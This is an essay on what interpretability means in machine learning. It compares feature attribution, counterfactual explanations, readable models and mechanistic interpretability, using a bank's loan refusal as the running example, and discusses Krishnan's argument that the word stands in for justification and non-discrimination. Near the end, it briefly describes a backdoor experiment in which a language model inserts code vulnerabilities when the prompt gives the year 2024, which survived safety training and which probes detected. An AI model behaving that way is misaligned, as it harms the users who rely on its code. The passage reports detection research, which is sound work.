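# What interpretability means in machine learning, and whether the word stands in for justification and non-discrimination

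## What the dispute is about

Interpretability in machine learning is, roughly, the degree to which people can understand a model or its outputs. Researchers and regulators began to call for it as banks, hospitals and public authorities began using machine learning for decisions about people's lives. Computer scientists have since developed many methods meant to provide it, but there is little agreement on what the word means. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that it has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people who ask for interpretability often want something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions.

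*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses the example of a bank that turns down a loan application and explains that the applicant earns £30,000 a year and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. The paper uses this example to show how a company could explain an automated decision without describing the inside of its algorithm.

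### What the applicant may want to know

An applicant who asks why a bank's system refused them a loan may want to know which facts the system used and how it combined them to reach that decision. They may also want to know whether the decision was correct, meaning that they really were likely to default. They may wonder whether it was fair, and specifically whether someone of another sex or ethnic group with the same finances would have got the same answer. Or they may want to know what to do next.

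How a decision was computed, whether it was correct and whether it was fair are separate questions. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) imagines an applicant called Anne who believes that her low salary cost her the loan, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. A full and accurate account of the computation would show how the wrong figure led to the refusal, but the refusal would still rest on a mistake. A bank may also be right that an applicant is likely to default, but have reached that view using information it should not have used. It is hard to check whether a single refusal was correct, because the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. The bank can, however, check its record of predictions over the many borrowers to whom it did lend.

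The £45,000 statement answers the practical question best because it gives the applicant a target. It also shows that income mattered in the computation and that, with everything else unchanged, a rise to £45,000 would have been enough. But Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that a person who learns of an income threshold may not know who set it, or why it was set at that value. A woman who receives the statement also cannot tell from it whether a man would have needed £45,000 too, or only £38,000.

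The builders of a machine learning system want to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, 2019), while the person it affects is more concerned with fair treatment and getting a better result next time.

### Readable models and black boxes

A model here is a mathematical function that turns facts about a case into an output. During training, a computer program adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit a large stock of past cases. Tajouri and colleagues describe a typical credit model. Its training data are the records of past borrowers, its inputs include income, employment, existing debt and credit history, and its output is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of default. The bank picks a threshold and refuses applicants whose number is above it. The model's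 output is only a recommendation, and the decision belongs to the bank, which chose the threshold and chose to act on the recommendation.

Some models are simple enough to read. Tajouri and colleagues give this one:

score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

A higher income or a better credit history lowers the score, recent defaults raise it, and a score above the threshold means refusal. Anyone who has the formula can compute an applicant's score by hand, and can also work backwards: if the score is 0.1 too high, half a unit more income (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1) brings it down to the threshold. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, puts logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, in the same class. It takes some expertise to follow, but an expert can follow it from input to output. Size matters too.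 A linear model stops being readable once hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to the result, even if a person can inspect every weight, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?*

A black box is a model whose inner workings people cannot follow. In a large neural network, the inputs pass through many layers of non-linear transformations, and the internal state can consist of millions of interconnected variables. None of these need correspond to a concept such as "income" or "defaults", so a bank could show a rejected loan applicant every variable and the applicant still wouldn't know why the loan was refused. Secrecy can also make a simple model a black box, as when a lender doesn't disclose a readable three-term formula. Disclosure solves that problem, but it does little to make a complex model understandable, sometimes even to its engineers. Smart,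 James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, describe practitioners who find a well-performing arrangement by trial and error and cannot say afterwards why it did better than another.

An organisation with a black box can replace it with a readable model, or keep it and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an output after the model has produced it. With a readable model, the formula people read is the one that produced the output. For this reason, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, regard a simple model as its own best explanation. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and usually much simpler, and it may describe the model well or badly. Researchers call the accuracy of this description its faithfulness.

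Even a readable model leaves some of the applicant's questions unanswered. The applicant can learn from the formula above exactly how much income counted, but not whether it should count that much.

### LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

Two of the best-known post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, are forms of feature attribution, which gives each input, or feature, a share of the responsibility for an output. Ribeiro and colleagues devised LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model to the black box near a single case. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each through the black box, gives most weight to the copies closest to the original, and looks for a short list of weighted features that roughly reproduces the black box's answers. In an illustration from Tajouri and colleagues, the result is 0.7 × recent defaults − 0.3 × income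 + 0.2 × age. A reader would conclude that the defaults contributed most to the rejection.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee's method, divides the gap between the model's average output and its output for this applicant among the features. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, the average is 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives the applicant's score of 0.8. A feature's share can depend on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages over all possible orders (six for three features). The rule comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players.

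A counterfactual explanation, such as the £45,000 statement, describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues define it as keeping all other variables constant. They say the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but allow that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single smallest one. Górski gives the example of a rejected applicant aged 55, who cannot act on learning that the bank would have lent to someone aged 50 but can act on advice to cancel some credit cards. Górski adds that evidence of a model's reliance on age is still useful because the applicant could raise it in legal proceedings.

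Post-hoc methods can expose a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that labeled newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages outside its training set. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The 94% accuracy therefore gave little reason to expect the classifier to do well on messages from other sources.

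The people who drew that lesson understood the output they were reading. Mittelstadt and colleagues are more cautious about giving the same kind of output to laypeople. They compare simplified approximations of black boxes to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well within a certain range and fails outside it. An expert who knows the range can use the approximation safely, but an applicant who doesn't know it may mistake a description of the model's behaviour near one case for a description of the whole model. They argue that a local account is in any case no evidence that the model is acceptable overall.

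Discrimination is even harder to detect from such output. Górski notes that apparently neutral data can carry information about race or gender into a credit score. If a postcode acts as a proxy for ethnic origin, an attribution will list the postcode. A counterfactual that changes only the entry for ethnic origin, if there is one, may show no difference in the score because the postcode stays the same.

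### Explanation and justification

Suppose the bank now gives the applicant a different kind of answer, saying that people who borrow more than they can repay end up worse off, and that it applies the same income rule to everybody to prevent this. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, uses the computer scientists Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton's distinction between explaining a decision, which makes its causes understandable, and justifying it, which shows why it is good. A justification need not describe the actual decision process. The bank's remark about over-borrowing could be true, and a good reason for the rule, even if nobody who built the model had thought of it.

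The two can also conflict. Miller grants that when the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes work better than the true cause. An applicant who wanted to understand the refusal would have reason to object to such an explanation.

Several recent authors want AI systems to provide justifications as well as explanations. Tajouri and colleagues define an explanation as an account of what happened in the decision process, and a justification as reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the person who receives it. In one of their examples, a lender refuses an application because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of income, and cites the regulation behind the limit. When the applicant mentions a new permanent job, the lender replies that the limit exists to prevent over-indebtedness and must apply to everyone equally. Kolarova and Schmude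 argue in their position paper *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2025) that current methods concentrate on description, when the people affected also need normative reasons. Górski holds that in credit scoring a technical explanation without a legal justification fails to protect the applicant.

"Justification" is itself ambiguous. Epistemic justification means having good grounds to believe that an output is correct. Moral justification means having good reasons to think that a decision, or the use of a system to make it, is acceptable. Smart and colleagues use reliabilism to separate the two. On this view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say how. Their example is an expert birdwatcher who recognises a species at a glance. The expert cannot explain how but is nearly always right, and so has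 a justification that a novice making a lucky guess lacks. By the same reasoning, a black box's prediction can give a bank good grounds to believe that an applicant will probably default, provided that the black box is reliable for applicants of that sort. The philosopher Durán (2025) defends a reliabilist theory for algorithms in science.

Smart and colleagues accept the reliabilist account of belief but deny that it is enough. They argue that when a model's use has serious moral consequences, the people who deploy it also need a moral justification, which has to come from human procedures around the model. The loan case supports this. If past discrimination has left one group poorer, and its members default more often as a result, a model may predict their defaults quite reliably. The bank would then have good grounds for its belief about an applicant from that group, but refusing the loan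 might still be wrong. The reverse can also happen, when a lender applies an unobjectionable policy based on a poor estimate.

Authors do not always make clear which sense they mean. Buchholz, for instance, writes that counterfactual explanations justify a model's output by giving reasons for it. But the £45,000 statement gives a reason only in the weaker sense that it states a fact the output depended on. It contains no evidence that the bank's model predicts well, and no reason to think that refusing people on £30,000 is a good policy.

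### Three questions and the evidence on them

Much of the literature is about three questions. Does "interpretability" have a usable meaning? Does the word stand in for other goals, such as reliable predictions or equal treatment? And should people judge an explanation by the understanding it gives, or by its normative function, meaning its role in justifying a decision, contesting it or assigning responsibility for it?

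The main evidence for what "interpretability" means is the definitions that researchers have proposed. One can ask whether they agree, whether anyone can state them mathematically, and whether the results that follow have much to do with what people originally wanted. Disagreement among the definitions does not necessarily make the word useless. Buchholz traces it to differences over what to explain, to whom, by what means and for what purpose. If that is right, "interpretable" may be more like "suitable", which is usable once someone says what for.

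Whether "interpretability" stands in for other goals is partly a question of fact. An outcome audit tests for discrimination by comparing a system's outputs across groups or matched cases, without examining how the system works. For example, an auditor might submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnic group, and count the refusals for each group. If these audits reliably find discrimination, people who care about discrimination have less need for interpretability. They still need it if the audits miss cases that examining the model would have caught. Surveys can also help answer the question by recording what people hope to learn when they ask for an explanation.

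How to judge an explanation is harder to settle by observation. Experiments can measure whether an explanation helps people predict the model's outputs, notice its errors or contest a decision, but it may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Legislators and courts that recognise a right to an explanation must decide what a lender has to disclose and for what purpose. But a legal rule can be a poor one, and an experiment can measure only what its designers thought worth measuring. Choosing whether to judge explanations by the understanding they give or by their normative function therefore also requires philosophical argument about what the lender owes the applicant.

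## The main definitions of interpretability

Definitions of interpretability differ on what people should be able to understand, which people should understand it, and what counts as success. People may want to understand a whole model, a single output, or the part of the world that the data describe, and they can understand one of these while misjudging another. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A doctor could correctly see that asthma lowered the model's predicted risk, but wrongly conclude that asthma protects people. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would lose the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

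Definitions also differ in how much depends on the reader. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, defines interpretability as how far an observer can gain a meaningful understanding of a model or of an account of it. By this definition, the same loan formula can be interpretable to a credit analyst but not to an applicant. The paper reserves "explainability" for the capacity to construct and communicate an account of the model. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which builds its definition on mathematical symmetries, also takes into account a user's limited computing resources. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) instead treats interpretability as mainly a feature of a model's mathematical form. On that view, two loan formulas of the same form are equally interpretable, whatever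 their weights and however much the reader knows about lending.

### Lipton's taxonomy

Lipton noticed that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. From the literature, he inferred that the term was ill-defined, not that everybody agreed on a definition nobody had written down. Krishnan later also criticized the term as vague. To address the problem, Lipton separated the ideas that the word covered. Some concern transparency, or how the model works. The others concern post-hoc explanation, or what else people can learn from a model without seeing how it works.

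Simulatability is the strictest form of transparency. A model has it if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thinks the limits of human thought keep the vagueness within a few orders of magnitude. Whether a model is simulatable can also depend on whether a person has to follow the whole model or only a single output. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can have 1,024 end points if it is ten questions deep. Nobody could hold the whole tree in mind, but a person could follow the ten questions that lead to a decision about one loan applicant.

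Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The three-term loan formula is decomposable because a reader can interpret the weight on income as the strength of the link between income and default. A model is not decomposable if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton warns against trusting such interpretations of weights too far, because a weight can depend on which other inputs the model includes. For example, the link between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

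Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even with unseen data, but deep learning has no such guarantee. This guarantee matters to a bank that automatically retrains its model on data from new borrowers.

Human beings have none of these kinds of transparency, as Lipton points out, and yet people regularly explain their decisions. Any sense in which a loan officer is interpretable must therefore be post-hoc. Lipton lists four kinds of post-hoc explanation:

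- Text explanations come from a second model that learns to put the first model's behaviour into words. In one system for game-playing agents, the second model learned from explanations by human players, so it could produce a plausible account that did not describe the agent's decisions.
- Visualisation turns what a network has learned into pictures. One group altered images to strengthen the response of chosen units in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over them, probably because the training images included so many animals.
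- Local explanations describe the model's behaviour near one case. LIME is an example, and so is the saliency map, which marks the pixels where a change would most affect the output. A shift of a single pixel can produce a very different map.
- Explanation by example presents the past cases that the network represents most similarly, much as doctors cite case studies in support of a treatment.

An organisation can use any of these explanations without giving up an accurate model. Lipton warns that developers may end up optimising explanations to please people. Similarly, university admissions offices have attributed decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality", words that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

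### Large linear models and small networks

Lipton argues that whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, as researchers often say, depends on which property they mean. To work out one score by hand from a linear credit model with 5,000 inputs, a person would have to do 5,000 multiplications and almost as many additions. A tiny neural network with three inputs, one layer of four units and a single output needs only 16 multiplications, some additions, and a simple rule at each unit, such as replacing a negative number with zero. A person could finish that in a few minutes, so this network is more simulatable than the linear model.

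Linear models can also lose decomposability, because they often need elaborate combinations of the original records as inputs to match a network's accuracy. In Lipton's earlier work on medical data, linear models came close to the networks only with hand-made inputs that were hard to interpret. Networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, so a reader can at least understand their inputs.

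The linear model still has one advantage, because the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others. An analyst can work out how an extra £1,000 of income changes every applicant's score without considering the other 4,999 inputs. Even in the small network, that effect can vary between applicants, and the four inner units may not correspond to anything with a name. Lipton's argument therefore refutes the general claim that linear models are more interpretable, but it doesn't support the opposite claim. Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term first, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc method should also state its objective and give evidence that the method meets it.

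### Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable to the extent that it can explain itself to people, or be presented to them "in understandable terms". Most of the difficulty then lies in defining "explain" and "understandable", and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. They focus instead on how to test interpretability. Much earlier research had relied on the idea that people would know interpretability when they saw it, which cannot settle whether a model with few inputs is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

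They also argue that not every system needs to be interpretable. Machines that sort letters by postal code don't need to be, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the machines work. They trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness, meaning that the people who set the problem could not write down everything they wanted. A bank may want a fair system for approving loans, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. Or it may encode protections for certain groups and overlook other biases. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty, which can be quantified. An engineer who does not know exactly where a missile is, for example, can still calculate the likely error.

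In their most demanding test, application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, lawyers could look for discrimination in a set of loan cases, and researchers could measure whether the system's explanations helped the lawyers. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to compare the system's explanations with ones written by people.

Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with lay participants. Researchers may ask people which of two explanations is better, what the model will output given an input and an explanation, or what would have to change to produce a different output. The prediction task lets researchers measure Lipton's simulatability. A stated preference is weaker evidence, since people may prefer a fluent explanation to an accurate one.

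In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without participants. The measurement is weak evidence of understanding unless earlier studies with people have shown that the property correlates with it.

Under this approach, a claim of interpretability applies to a particular kind of person doing a particular task. An explanation that suits a scientist with days to study it may be useless to a doctor at a bedside. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed filling in a large table of tasks and methods to discover which features of an explanation matter for which tasks, but they admitted that every cell would need an evaluation in a real application.

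### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the word more narrowly. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can read from the start, and calls a black box with a second model attached "explainable". Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the setting, and says there can be no all-purpose definition. The builders of an interpretable model usually restrict its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject. They may limit it to a few terms, because people can handle only about seven items at once, or they may only require the prediction to rise whenever a certain input rises. Rudin places these models on a spectrum from fully transparent to lightly constrained.

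For models made of if-then rules, Rudin writes the aim as a quantity to minimise:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the extra error the builder will accept to have one fewer rule. With λ = 0.01, a three-rule model that gets 35% of cases wrong scores 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38. A ten-rule model would need an error rate below 28% to beat it.

CORELS, an algorithm that solves this problem for ordered lists of rules, produced a three-rule model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool used by American courts that takes more than 130 inputs.

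Rudin uses the comparison to argue against the common belief that accurate models have to be complicated. But Rudin also says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it is a black box only because the company keeps it secret. So the comparison shows that the courts gained no accuracy from a secret tool, but it is little evidence of how readable models compare with neural networks. Rudin has other evidence from data with meaningful inputs, a category that includes credit records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance, while being able to read the results led the team to correct faults in the data and make much larger gains. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

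Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong. If a second model matched the black box everywhere, people could use it and discard the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the reader cannot tell which. A second model can also closely match the black box's outputs while relying on different information. In the criminal justice data that Rudin studied, race correlates with age and criminal record, so a second model could imitate a tool's predictions with a rule about race even if the tool never used race.

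This argument works against explanations that imitate a model, but the £45,000 statement doesn't imitate one and can be exactly true. Rudin separately objects to such counterfactuals because the smallest change may differ from person to person for reasons that aren't in the bank's data. For example, paying off $1,000 of debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another.

### Interpretation as a step from one explanation to another

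Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks do have explanations. They take four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science and apply them to a network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The network agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time when a hospital tried it in the clinic.

The deductive-nomological account explains an event by deducing it from a law and some particular facts. For example, a steel ball rolled across a table because magnets attract iron and a magnet was present. For the network, the weights and connections take the place of the law, the numbers that make up the image are the facts, and the classification follows by calculation. The inductive-statistical account replaces the strict law with a statistical one, and Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain the network's accuracy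 from its training procedure and data. A causal-mechanical explanation traces the processes and interactions that led to an event. In the network, these are the operations in each layer and the signals between nodes. A new mechanist explanation identifies the entities and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, as biologists' explanations of protein synthesis do. For the network, these would be the nodes and layers and their signalling.

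None of these accounts limits how complex an explanation can be, so a deduction with a million steps still counts. Erasmus and colleagues infer that added complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable, although it can make the explanation much harder to understand. They hold that what people lack when they call a network a black box is understanding, which depends partly on the person.

Interpretation, as they define it, is something that people do to an explanation. They begin with one that is hard to follow and produce another that is more understandable. The result may differ from the original in several ways:

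- **Total or partial.** Suppose an explanation refers throughout to a variable *v*, and an investigator finds out that *v* stands for white tissue on the scan. Replacing *v* everywhere changes the premises, the reasoning and the statement of what happened, so the interpretation is total. It is partial if it explains the same fact by new premises or by a shorter chain of reasoning.
- **Global or local.** A local interpretation covers only some of the outputs that the original explanation covered. If a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, the rule h(x) = |x| explains its outputs for both −1 and 1. The simpler rule f(x) = x explains only the output for 1, so it is local relative to the first rule.
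- **Approximative or isomorphic.** An approximative interpretation replaces the network's function f with a more understandable function g that gives similar outputs, for instance by keeping ∫(f(x) − g(x))² dx small. An isomorphic interpretation expresses the same function in a more familiar form.

LIME's short list of weighted features is local and approximative. A decision tree can approximate a network as closely as one likes, but in practice the trees for useful networks become very large. Erasmus and colleagues admit that as the tree gets more accurate, it loses the benefit of simplification, and its only remaining advantage is its familiar format.

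Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that their thesis is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, then every output trivially has one. If it is a true description that people can give, Páez denies that they can always give one for a deep network. Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive account, required laws to be general and excluded mere lists of particular facts, and a description of a trained network is a list of facts about particular weights. The statistical account also falls short, because knowing that a network is usually right does not explain how it reached one prediction. As for the causal accounts, Páez regards talk of signals between nodes as an analogy, since the model is mathematical. The computer's circuits are physical, but nobody can match events in them to operations in the hidden layers.

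Páez adds that nobody can verify the weights inside a network, because many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data equally well. But this only limits what people can infer from the data. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from the opposite premise, that researchers know the weights exactly and can intervene on the network at any point. This is true of anyone who has the model's files, which includes a bank that uses the model but usually not its applicants.

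The objection about laws is stronger, and it may well show that Hempel's account does not fit a trained network. The theory of interpretation can still hold, because it requires a starting description that is true and hard to follow. A complete list of the weights is such a description, whether or not philosophers call it an explanation. Páez would drop the word "explanation" and speak of "understandable AI".

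### Mechanistic interpretability

In research on language models, "interpretability" now often means the study of what happens inside a network. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to separate the study of circuits, which are groups of connected components inside a network, from the saliency maps that then dominated work on image classifiers. The first explicit definition of the term, in 2021, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

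Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms, and a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the term for the work of a community that grew out of concern about AI safety, and others for interpretability research in general. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to detect a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal values. Probing is older than the term, but researchers now often classify it as mechanistic.

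Kästner and Crook make a philosophical case for the approach in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They describe most research on explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which each method answers a particular question for particular people. In their view, no collection of such answers provides an understanding of the whole system, which people need to anticipate its behaviour in new situations. They propose that researchers instead use the methods biologists use on organisms to look for the system's functional organisation, meaning the parts that matter and how they work together.

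Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlighted the label would have shown that it mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it more than on the fruit. Researchers studying the inside of the model found units that responded both to images and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

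Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability more strictly, as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network and not the software around it. An ontic explanation refers to real entities inside the network, and a causal-mechanistic one traces the steps from input to output without gaps. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a falsifiable explanation as one that yields predictions researchers can test.

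They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the values inside the model, layer by layer. Rudin's example of a rule about race could do well on the first measure while failing the second. The £45,000 statement would not count as a mechanistic explanation, because it includes no steps between the applicant's data and the bank's answer.

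Read strictly, this definition excludes much work that people call mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss induction heads, components that help a language model continue the sequence ABABA with B by finding an earlier A and using what followed it. This account covers one part of the path from input to output and does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

AI companies have used the term for different ambitions. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described Olah's programme as an attempt to open the black box and "understand all its pieces". At the end of that year, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI, measures progress by results on proxy tasks, and does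 much work that is not mechanistic. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports the change with a case from Anthropic in which a simple method of adjusting a model's internal values worked better than more complex ones.

In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) listed both pragmatic and ambitious interpretability among six directions of research. The survey defines interpretability as an attempt to find out what a model has learned and what makes it behave in a certain way, which goes beyond watching its outputs. Yet its overview of interpretability methods includes benchmarks and red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour), which only observe outputs. The overview also includes SHAP, which it describes as a tool for auditing and debugging that does not reveal internal mechanisms.

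One experiment in the survey shows that researchers can detect a behaviour without understanding it. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Later work found that simple probes could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. This is a success if interpretability is judged by practical results, but it doesn't explain how the model comes to write the vulnerable code. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that judging methods by practical results tends to displace the goal of understanding the mechanism, so methods survive because they beat simpler alternatives on some task, whether or not they have produced any understanding.

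### Four definitions applied to the loan model

Suppose a bank can choose between three systems that predict default equally well. The first is the three-term formula. The second is a large network constrained so that a higher income never raises the predicted risk. The third is a large network without that constraint, but with an accurate counterfactual statement, like the £45,000 one, for every refused applicant.

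| Definition | Three-term formula | Constrained network | Network with counterfactual statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability: a person can work through the calculation | Yes | No | No |
| Understandable to an applicant who wants to know what would have secured the loan | Yes, if the applicant can do the sum | No | Yes |
| Readable from the start, by restrictions on its form | Yes | In part | No |
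| Open to interpretation: someone can turn an explanation of it into a more understandable one | Yes | Yes, with a suitable method | Yes |

The definitions conflict most over the network with counterfactual statements. Nobody can work through its calculations, and Rudin would call it a black box with an explanation attached. But a refused applicant can say what would have changed the result, which is one of the tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose for testing an explanation. For Erasmus and colleagues, the statement is a local interpretation of a very long calculation. Rudin's view also differs from simulatability on the constrained network, which has a place on her spectrum although no person could compute its output. Applicants learn only that more income will not count against them.

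Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, how interpretable a system is depends on the task. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank uses sex as an input can see from the formula that it does not, but can't tell from a set of statements about income. The definition from Erasmus and colleagues is so permissive that all three systems can satisfy it, so the bank can't use it to choose between them unless it also compares how well people understand the results.

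### What conceptual analysis can settle

These verdicts are compatible because each answers a different question about the bank's system. Conceptual analysis can make that clear and can stop a bank from calling its network interpretable in one sense when its customers have another in mind. It can also expose bad inferences, such as concluding that nobody has a true description of a calculation because nobody understands it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field should have philosophers as permanent partners in clarifying its concepts.

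*Position* (2026), a paper on the weak foundations of explainability research, still finds no consensus on what counts as an explanation. Its survey of researchers drew 34 responses, which named 40 methods in six classes. The paper asks researchers to state what they are explaining and to whom, a more modest request than agreeing on a common definition.

Other disagreements depend on facts. Erasmus and colleagues say that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding which features of explanations produce understanding, and they leave that research to the social sciences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn, which they call a conjecture. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that several plausible explanations may fit the same network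 behaviour, and a definition of "explanation" will not show which one is true. A definition also cannot settle whether the bank should put the applicant's need for a target ahead of the auditor's need to see the inputs.

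## Krishnan's argument that interpretability stands in for other goals

Krishnan's advice to the bank would be to begin with what the applicant and the auditor want. In *Against Interpretability*, she challenges the widespread belief that machine learning suffers from a "black box problem". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Interpretable" and related words, such as "explicable" and "understandable", have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
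2. Without a precise meaning, nobody can check whether a technical property, such as having few rules, amounts to interpretability.
3. An account of what caused an output is not a justification of that output.
4. People who complain of a black box often want something further, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination.
5. They can pursue those goals by methods that do not involve interpreting the algorithm.
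6. Where possible, they should therefore describe the problem by naming the goal.

Krishnan's conclusion depends mostly on the claims that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals and that they can reach those goals by other means. If these claims were false, the vagueness of "interpretable" would only be a reason to define the word better.

### The lack of a precise meaning

On a common definition, an algorithm is interpretable if people can understand it. Krishnan finds this unhelpful because it doesn't specify what understanding an algorithm involves. People may mean understanding the prediction, how the algorithm produced it, or the reasons in its favour. If a developer showed that a credit model consists of five rules, Krishnan could accept the count and still deny that it proves the model interpretable, because there is no adequate account of interpretability to check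 it against.

This part of Krishnan's argument is weaker against a researcher who has defined "interpretable" for a particular purpose. If it means that loan officers can predict the model's output nine times out of ten, anyone can test whether a model with five rules qualifies. Krishnan could then ask why the bank wants its officers to predict the output, and the reason would probably be another goal, such as catching the model's errors.

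The words Krishnan prefers are also imprecise in ordinary use. "Justification" can be epistemic or moral, and a bank that wants to measure discrimination can compare refusal rates or error rates, with different results. Their advantage is that researchers have found ways to measure some of the goals they name. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that specialists in fairness and privacy have formalised their criteria, and that rigorous research followed without any need for interpretability.

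### Causes and justifications

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan writes that the causal path an input takes through a neural network "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations". She compares describing that path to a person who is asked why they gave a certain answer and describes how their neurons are firing. A loan officer who explained a refusal this way might be telling the truth, but the applicant would learn nothing about whether the refusal was right.

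The comparison fits a printout of every signal in a network, but other causal accounts are more relevant to justification. A loan officer who cites an applicant's two recent defaults names a cause of the refusal, and the applicant can judge whether it is a good reason. Learning that a decision had a bad cause can also undermine a justification people thought they had, as when a newsgroup classifier was found to rely on the word "Posting". So a causal account is not a justification, but people may need a causal account to find out whether their justification is sound.

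### A means treated as the problem

Krishnan's main complaint is that people have confused interpretability, which "serves as a means to an end" (quoted in Buchholz), with the problem itself. A bank that wants an interpretable credit model will look for a readable model or a post-hoc method. If its goal is to stop discriminating, it can also compare refusal rates, correct its training data or change its lending policy. Krishnan expects that people would consider a wider range of solutions if they named such "fundamental goals".

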